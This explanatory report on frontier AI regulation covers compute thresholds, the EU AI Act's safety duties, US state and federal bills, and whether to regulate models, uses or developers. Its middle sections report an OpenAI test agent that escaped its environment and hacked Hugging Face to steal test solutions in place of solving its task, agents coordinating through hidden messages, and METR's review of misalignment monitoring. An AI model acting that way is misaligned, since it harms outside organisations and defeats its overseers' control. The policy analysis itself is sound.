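China's rules differ most from the others. A modest model behind a popular public app may need a security assessment, while a far more capable one that a company uses only internally does not. That makes sense for a government worried about what the public reads, but it would do little about incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which involved unreleased OpenAI models.

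The revoked American order was the only measure in the table with a separate threshold for biology. That threshold, 10²³ operations, would have covered the largest version of ESM3, which Qureshi and colleagues say was trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP. The thresholds that replaced the order's are a hundred times higher than ESM3's training compute and apply only to foundation models.

In California, New York and the FRONTIER Act, the developer's size determines who has the heavier duties. The FRONTIER Act has two tiers above its base tier. To count as "large", a developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the top group at roughly five companies. An earlier draft used revenue alone,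 so a lab with billions from investors but no revenue could have trained a frontier model without any obligations to the government. The July text closed this loophole by removing the revenue test from the base tier.

### The case for counting compute

A company knows its training compute before there is a model to test. If a regulator waited for test results, the developer might already be using the model internally, as OpenAI was when its models reached Hugging Face. Knowing the compute early lets the FRONTIER Act cover any company that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, and lets the EU ask for notice before the main training run.

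Compute is also easy to measure, and an outsider with access to the developer's cloud bills could check the reported figure. A developer has far more room to argue about what a model can do.

Small companies benefit too, because they cannot cross the line by accident. Suppose a rented chip costs $2 an hour and sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. One dollar then buys

(4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) / 2 = 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations

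and 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. At the EU's threshold, the bill is about $14 million. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised it for covering only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and sparing start-ups, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

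Some lawmakers would rather set the limit in dollars. The AI Kill Switch Act, another federal bill, would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A dollar limit is easy to understand, but as chips get cheaper, companies can train with more compute before the law applies. Halving the price of an operation would double that amount.

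Training compute is related to a model's ability. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, and the leading developers tend to put their best methods and most of their chips into the same models. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, therefore defend the compute threshold as a first filter, which picks out models for closer examination and leaves the decision about safeguards to other evidence. A filter can be useful for this purpose despite a fair number of errors, so the main concern is how quickly the errors are growing.

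### The same ability for less

Developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The 95% interval was wide, from five to 14 months. At the central rate, a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2023 would need only

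10²⁵ / 2^(36/8) ≈ 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP

three years later. That is less than a twentieth of the EU's threshold for extra duties, and only about four times the level at which a language model normally counts as general-purpose.

More recent figures appear to show costs falling even faster. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, a score of 75% cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate. In November, Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

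These figures are costs of running a model, so they do not show that the compute needed to train one fell 13-fold a year. Cheaper chips and better software for serving users also lower running costs, without changing the training compute that the law counts. But part of the saving usually comes from smaller models, which take less compute to train on the same data. The figures therefore point in the same direction as the older estimate, but they do not give a rate for training.

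The rate at which the required compute falls determines how long a threshold stays useful. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. If the compute needed to produce it halves every eight months, it will fall below 10²⁶ FLOP after about 27 months and below 10²⁵ after about 53. Until it falls below a given threshold, that threshold covers every model with the ability. If the compute fell 13-fold a year, as the cost of use has, the periods would shrink to about 11 and 22 months, leaving regulators much less time to act.

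Distillation can shorten the wait further. The small student of DeepSeek-R1 that outscored a much larger Llama model on Burden and colleagues' tests is an example. The developers published enough about both models to work out the compute with the usual formula:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.73 |
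| DeepSeek-R1's 14B student | 14 billion | 18 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 4.13 |

The Llama model's training compute is well above the EU's threshold, while the student's is just over a seventh of it. Adding the compute of the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, still leaves the total below half the threshold. DeepSeek-R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

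One pair of models, both now old, cannot establish how often this happens. The student's style of training also gave it an advantage on tests of reasoning. But the student outperformed a model trained with 25 times as much compute, and that gap is too large to blame on errors in the estimates. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this problem by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

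The compute used to run a model is not counted. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it first reasons for 99,000 tokens, it uses a hundred times as much compute and may solve a problem it would otherwise have failed, but its legal status stays the same. The reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length does count towards the FRONTIER Act's threshold, as does other fine-tuning.

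METR's work at Anthropic was a sign that the link is weakening. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up there.

### Should the threshold rise or fall?

The largest training runs have been growing, while the compute needed for any given ability has been shrinking. A fixed compute threshold therefore falls further below the largest runs, and models under it can reach abilities that once required more compute than the threshold. The table starts from GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Its figures are based on the assumptions that the largest runs grew fourfold a year, the rate in Bengio's reports of 2024 and 2025, and that the compute needed for a fixed ability halved every eight months.

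| End of year | Largest training run (FLOP) | Compute for what took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 2025 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 4.4 × 10²³ |

At these rates, the gap between the columns grows about elevenfold a year, so the conclusion holds even though the real figures will differ. A law should raise its threshold if it is meant for the most advanced models, and lower it if it is meant for every model that could do a certain amount of damage.

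The EU's definition is of the first kind, since it refers to the most advanced models. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold and add other indicators, such as benchmarks. In April 2026, its Q&A page still gave the threshold as 10²⁵. Keeping the threshold low errs on the side of caution, and providers of weaker models can argue that the extra duties should not apply to them. But reviewing each argument takes time that officials could spend examining stronger models.

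The FRONTIER Act targets catastrophic risk, which it defines as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, in a single incident. The compute that a model needs to pose such a risk should fall over time, but the July text would only let the responsible official raise the compute threshold. The official would have to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", which is odd, because better algorithms are a reason to lower it. *Congress moves at tech pace* recommends giving the official the power to lower the threshold.

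The best argument for raising it is that an ability becomes less dangerous once it is common. Defenders have had time to prepare, and a criminal gains little from a new model if older ones offer the same help. This may well be true of some cyberattacks, where defenders can repair the flaws that models find. It is much less convincing for biological weapons, because having more models that could help make one doesn't protect anybody. The bill gives the argument limited support. It excludes the risk from information that is already public, but only if people can get that information in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

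Other American measures are harder to adjust in any direction. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. An earlier federal bill would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition to replace the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but Congress would have had to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Even the FRONTIER Act requires a review only every two years. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls to an eighth of its starting level in that time.

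A single compute threshold also gives companies a reason to train just below it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports critics' concern that SB 53 creates a "regulatory cliff". A company planning a run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations could cut it by 5% and avoid the law with very little loss of ability. This is a minor problem while the leading companies train far above the threshold, because they would not give up nine tenths of a training run to avoid the law's requirements. It becomes more serious as better methods allow models trained just below the threshold to compete.

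### How many models are above the line

Developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it, and their counts differ in how they treat doubtful cases. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025 and at least 201 above 10²³ FLOP by July 2025. Both counts are certainly higher now, after more than a year of new releases. Epoch AI also projected that about ten models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026.

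In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶ (90% intervals). They expected each year to add more models than the one before. A tier that began with a few chatbots could then hold hundreds of models, many of them several generations old. The number of officials reading safety assessments would need to grow at a similar pace, or they would have to read each assessment less carefully.

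Kumar and Manning compared this with a moving threshold, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. A moving threshold would work well for a law about the most advanced models. It would not address a dangerous capability that had spread to models trained with less compute, so a regulator would still need capability tests and a power like the EU's to designate a model below the threshold.

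A moving threshold also requires knowing the size of the largest training run, which companies keep secret from each other. The Commission is better placed than most to find out, because providers that notify it must report their compute to two significant figures.

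## What safety assessment does the law require, and what has it shown so far?

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act gives providers of models in its top tier four extra duties. They must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on from attack. The Act leaves the method largely open. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) adds detail in ten commitments, which the EU published in July 2025 as the safety chapter of a voluntary code. Following the Code is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act, but it is not conclusive proof.

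### The assessment, step by step

Suppose a company is developing a top-tier model. It first writes a framework setting out when it will test the model, which levels of ability would require more safeguards, and when it expects to reach the next level. It sends the AI Office an unredacted copy. During training, the company runs quick tests at points chosen in advance, such as when training compute reaches certain amounts. It must complete a full assessment before release.

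In the full assessment, the company first identifies risks. It must consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then writes scenarios for each risk, such as one in which a criminal gang uses the model to attack hospitals.

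Next, the company analyses each risk. It collects outside evidence such as incident records and forecasts, tests the model, works out how the harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate". Some testing must be open-ended, to give testers a chance of finding unexpected behaviour.

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the results with its own risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must also leave a safety margin, because the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may not have shown its full ability, and attackers may bypass the safeguards. If the risk is too high, the company must withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again.

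This step gives companies the most freedom. Samwald and colleagues don't set a maximum risk, so a company that tolerates more risk can release a model that a more cautious competitor would hold back, as long as the company justifies its tiers to the AI Office.

Safeguards can include training the model to refuse certain requests or giving it only to vetted users at first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The company must also guard the model's parameters against theft. It must plan for outside attackers, including a team roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It must plan for insiders as well, which the Code defines to include an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. A model less capable than one anybody can download is exempt from the security commitment, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

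By the time of release, the company normally gives the AI Office a report on the model. In it, the company explains why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. It also includes at least five random samples from each relevant test, so that officials can read what the model did. The company usually has to update the report on its best models every six months, or sooner if something important changes. Models can improve a great deal in six months, so a report can become outdated if the company doesn't recognise an important change when it happens.

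The company must also make particular people responsible for all this. One arrangement that satisfies the Code is for a board committee to oversee risk and for an executive who does not also run research or products to monitor it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets this commitment and gives a detailed checklist.

Finally, the company has to report serious incidents. The first report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each deadline is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

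### Assessing a model without a fixed purpose

The four compulsory risks partly substitute for the intended purpose that a medical device would have, because they give assessors something definite to test for. The company must also explain its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into products, and revise its report if those assumptions prove materially wrong.

This approach works best for dangerous capabilities that are already known, such as Mythos Preview's hacking ability. The search for further risks is weaker. Samwald and colleagues give public mental health as an example to consider, but under the EU definition a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced models. Even a weak chatbot can reinforce a delusion, so a provider could reasonably argue that this harm is outside the assessment, however many people it affects. Providers also have little incentive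 to look hard for risks that would bring them more work.

### Who signed, and what California requires

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that don't sign have the same duties under the Act but must show in another way that they meet them.

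California's SB 53 relies more on publication. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes its risk assessments and their results. The developer must also send assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services and report critical safety incidents there, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*. Each model's report must list its intended uses, and for a general-purpose model that list could be very long or very vague.

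The EU's system gives officials much more information than California's does, but the public receives only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce a risk. California gives the public more but lets developers describe their own approach to most of the work. The frameworks it requires developers to write must cover risks from their internal use of their models, a clear advantage over the EU Act. Neither system relies entirely on developers' own claims, but Illinois has gone further. In 2026 it passed the first US law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

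### The AI Office's first four months

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model and test it, require safeguards, and have a model withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

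The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough. This approach suits the small AI Office, which had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had proposed adding 38 staff, subject to the 2027 budget.

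In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, which would delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Omnibus postponed those rules but left enforcement for general-purpose models on schedule. The EU therefore supervises a model's developer before it applies the high-risk rules to a company that uses the model to screen job applicants.

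The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives 24 August. The earlier date must be closer, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesman about the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, quoted in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

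More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in the informal discussions. Virkkunen said some leading developers had not received a safety request because the Commission was already in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

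*قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (Arab48, 2026) reports that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, and notes that a request does not establish a breach. Three days later, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

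Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably influence how the law is enforced for years. So far the AI Office has shown that it will ask formal questions when voluntary answers are inadequate. The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic will better indicate whether it is willing to do more.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems. The intruder was an agent running on OpenAI models. OpenAI had been testing the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than usual, in an environment it intended to be closed. The agent got out. It seems to have inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and it tried to get them instead of solving the assigned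 problem.

According to Hugging Face's reconstruction, summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the agent used two flaws in the software that processes datasets. One exposed passwords and other credentials, and the other let the agent run its own code on Hugging Face's machines. Investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with hacking tests, so the damage was small compared with what the agent had shown it could do.

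Large-scale cyberattacks are one of the four risks the Code requires providers to assess, and OpenAI was testing for this kind of ability when its agent escaped. To measure a model's full ability, testers often have to remove its safeguards and encourage it to attack something. Testing for a dangerous skill can therefore be dangerous, and test environments have to become more secure as models improve.

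| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The behaviour that led to the attack appears in OpenAI's research environment |
| 9–13 July | The agent attacks Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 31 July | Commission officials say OpenAI briefed them before its involvement became public |
| 2 August | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first requests for information |
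| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report on the attack |
| 20 September | Another OpenAI agent escapes during training |
| 14 October | Euronews reports the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

Commission officials said OpenAI told them about the incident before it became public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). But OpenAI had been slow to discover that it was responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), it found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting a breach starts only when a company knows its model was involved, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time to report.

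Better monitoring might have prevented the attack. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company traced the behaviour back more than two months and blamed poor alignment as much as poor security.

It is unclear whether the AI Act covered what OpenAI was doing. The Act's definition excludes models used only for research and development before release, and some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover testing. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. This reading would let the Commission investigate after an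 escape, but the duty to prevent one would begin too late to be much use. The Code's signatories promise to assess and reduce risks during development as well, but the promise is voluntary, and a court might not treat it as a legal duty.

### OpenAI's pause and its safety cases

OpenAI had tightened its security before 20 September, when, according to California's complaint, an agent left its closed environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has yet tested these allegations.

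OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the barriers. Staff can also order a central system to halt a job, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds. The agent in the Hugging Face attack averaged about three actions a minute, a rate that allows about 370 actions in two hours but only about two in 35 seconds. This is an improvement, but the 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, and the delay in September seems to have come before anyone did.

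OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular step. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. These reviews would fill the gap in the Act if OpenAI applied them strictly, because the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model. A safety case also puts the burden of proof on the company. But OpenAI both writes the argument and makes the decision, and it can change the procedure.

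### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is an example of such an argument that outsiders have examined. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the 186-page report considers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, up from its previous rating of very low.

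METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic showed METR but left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

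A low risk that depends on limited ability may not stay low. The chance of a catastrophe is roughly the chance that a model is misaligned, times the chance that such a model could cause one, times the chance that the safeguards fail. With invented figures of 10%, 1% and 50%, the result is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or 0.05%

If a later model raised the middle figure to 20% and nothing else changed, the risk would be 1%, or 20 times as high. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, so this kind of reassurance needs to be renewed often. The Code usefully requires a company to tell the AI Office in advance what would undermine its case for release. A company whose case relies on its model's limited ability should be able to name the ability that would make the case fail.

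METR's conclusion is awkward for both sides of the debate about assessment. Outside review of a company's report worked, in that it found serious weaknesses and explained what the rating depended on. But even a good assessment could not establish that the models were aligned, because the evidence needed to do so does not yet exist.

### What developers know and others don't

METR could judge Anthropic's monitoring only because Anthropic showed it unpublished examples. Almost everyone else, including most regulators, depends on what developers decide to disclose. OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The behaviour had appeared in May, so the independent analysis covered one week of a period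 of more than two months.

California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for not disclosing some. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI's spokesman said every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that the suit singles out one company. If other labs do have the same problem, the number of incidents there matters too, but outsiders don't know it.

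The EU can obtain such information in several ways. Providers must report serious incidents and answer formal requests truthfully. Companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office, and employees can use a confidential whistleblower tool, according to WTOP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). But a formal request works best when officials already know what to ask. Before July, few would have thought to ask OpenAI whether its agents were leaving messages for one another. METR and Redwood found that the agents had coordinated the attack this way.

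Evaluators who work inside a company can notice things that nobody outside would think to ask about. METR tried this on a small scale early in 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

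OpenAI followed in November by reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. These arrangements go further than the access the Code promises outside evaluators after a model's release, because embedded staff may also see unreleased models and internal failures, which were the important evidence in the Hugging Face case.

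The comparison with banks is only partly right, because bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers, while METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation. At OpenAI, the agreed scope could exclude the source of a problem. METR works with both companies, so it may overlook the same problem at both. The AI Office has the legal power to demand access to a model on the market and evaluate it, but in July its safety team had only 38 people to cover every provider in the top tier.

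## Should the law regulate the model, its uses or its developer?

Product law does not easily cover the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the models involved and no customer had chosen a use for them. Lawmakers who want to prevent similar attacks have to decide whether to regulate whoever makes a risky model, whoever puts one to a risky use, or any company that develops AI on a large scale.

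In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) separate the choice of trigger, the fact that brings somebody under the law, from the choice of duties that follow. The trigger and the duties need not concern the same thing. For example, a law could apply to a company because of the size of its model, but regulate how the company vets its staff.

### The case for regulating the model

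*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons for regulating the most capable models: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model can fail, and the abilities can spread quickly to other people. Rules for particular sectors, such as hospitals, would not cover a criminal who discovers that a model can design a weapon.

After a model is released, it may be too late to withdraw it. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to the parameters of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. The next month, a team at Stanford spent less than $600 training LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that regulators have to step in during development as well as after release.

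Contributors to that paper included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Some of the industry's sharpest critics also wanted rules for developers. In April 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Gebru, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) argued against exempting general-purpose models. More than 50 people and institutions signed it, according to the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*.

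Gebru and colleagues were concerned with harms that models were already causing, including producing hate speech and repeating phone numbers and medical documents from their training data. A company that builds on a model usually cannot inspect that data, so it cannot find the cause. They also objected to a clause in the Council's draft that let developers escape their duties by excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions, unless they had good reason to expect misuse. The clause would have made small customers responsible for choices that only the developer could make.

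Gebru and colleagues overstate their case when they write that such harms can be addressed only in the model, because a customer can add a filter that blocks anything resembling a phone number. But a filter catches only what its maker thought of, and every customer would have to build one.

### The case for regulating uses

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known argument for looking beyond the model in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2024. They favour resilience over restricting models. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the reader to a harmful web page. The email may be an ordinary note about a deadline, and the harmful part is the page, which the model isn't shown. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. The better defences are email scanners and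 lists of dangerous web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

Safety engineers have long assessed systems for particular uses. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Sector regulators also know their fields. A banking supervisor can recognise an unfair loan decision that AI specialists might miss. But Coglianese (2023), in *Regulating Machine Learning*, warns that even these expert agencies will have to build their data science skills and cope with a great variety of AI.

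Narayanan and Kapoor argue more cautiously than their essay's title suggests. The essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They make an exception for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on *Frontier AI Regulation*, replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept much of this by making their exceptions.

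Rules on use work less well when a model deceives or blackmails its own user. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that such a tendency would have arisen in training and that the user can rarely detect it. A rule on use would make the user, who is the likely victim, responsible for preventing the harm.

### The three governments' paper of November 2023

Industry groups opposed rules on general-purpose AI from early on. In 2022 BSA, which represents software companies, argued that including general-purpose AI in the AI Act would defeat the Act's purpose of regulating well-defined high-risk uses. France, Germany and Italy made much the same argument in November 2023, near the end of the negotiations.

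Italy, France and Germany argued in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such". For foundation models, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would have had to follow codes of conduct and publish a model card, a short document on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. An official body could have checked the cards, but there would have been no penalties at first.

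Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* called the paper a U-turn and reported that it made a compromise with the European Parliament look less likely. The Parliament wanted binding rules. The final Act, agreed three weeks later, went against the three governments on the main points but resembles their paper in others:

| Proposal of November 2023 | The AI Act |
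|---|---|
| Self-regulation through codes of conduct | Binding duties, with a voluntary code as one way to meet them |
| No second tier for some foundation models | A top tier with extra safety duties |
| A model card for every foundation model | Documentation for general-purpose models |
| A distinction between models and general-purpose systems | Separate definitions of the two |
| No penalties until after a period of observation | Duties from August 2025, fines possible from August 2026 |

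The second dispute probably helped small developers. The three governments wanted their commitments to bind small and large companies alike, according to Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), but the Act exempts most small developers from its heaviest duties.

### The case for regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the five to ten American companies that build the most advanced AI. For example, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. They don't say how strict the rules should be, but they list options from disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear power plants.

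Supporters of regulating the developer argue mainly that some dangers don't come from any one model. A thief might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor the company's AI. A company might quietly abolish its safety committee or use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, a company might own a skilled agent that knows nothing about pathogens and a weak model that knows a great deal about them. Tests of each could look reassuring, but the company could combine them.

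Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. Regulators supervise the bank because its mistakes can make a safe account risky overnight. They can approve drugs one at a time, since a maker's later actions rarely make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory. The bank comparison works well for a chatbot that runs on its developer's own machines, but less well for an open-weight model, which is more like a drug because its developer has little control over it after release.

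Regulating the company would also avoid arguments about when a modified model becomes a new one. The company would report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities in any of its models. It would also report whenever it planned something that might add a serious risk, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a product.

A spending limit can leave out companies that train very large models. If training a model at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, a company could spend $900 million a year, put half of it into training, and produce three such models without reaching the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that rules for the largest companies will not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models, and that they have no very good answer to this.

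### Making companies manage their own risks

Lawmakers have to choose what the law requires as well as whom it covers. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare a foundation model to a Swiss army knife and consider four ways to regulate it, including detailed instructions, performance standards and liability. Detailed instructions suit a product with one job, but no single set fits a model with thousands. A performance standard, such as a maximum error rate, lets the company choose its method, but the regulator has to measure the result for every function. Liability applies only after harm has occurred, and a court has to trace that harm to its cause.

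They prefer the fourth, management-based regulation. The regulator requires a company to look for hazards in its own work, plan how to control them, check that the controls work and keep records. The United States has regulated seafood processors this way since 1997, because the hazards in canned tuna differ from those in raw oysters and each processor knows its own plant best.

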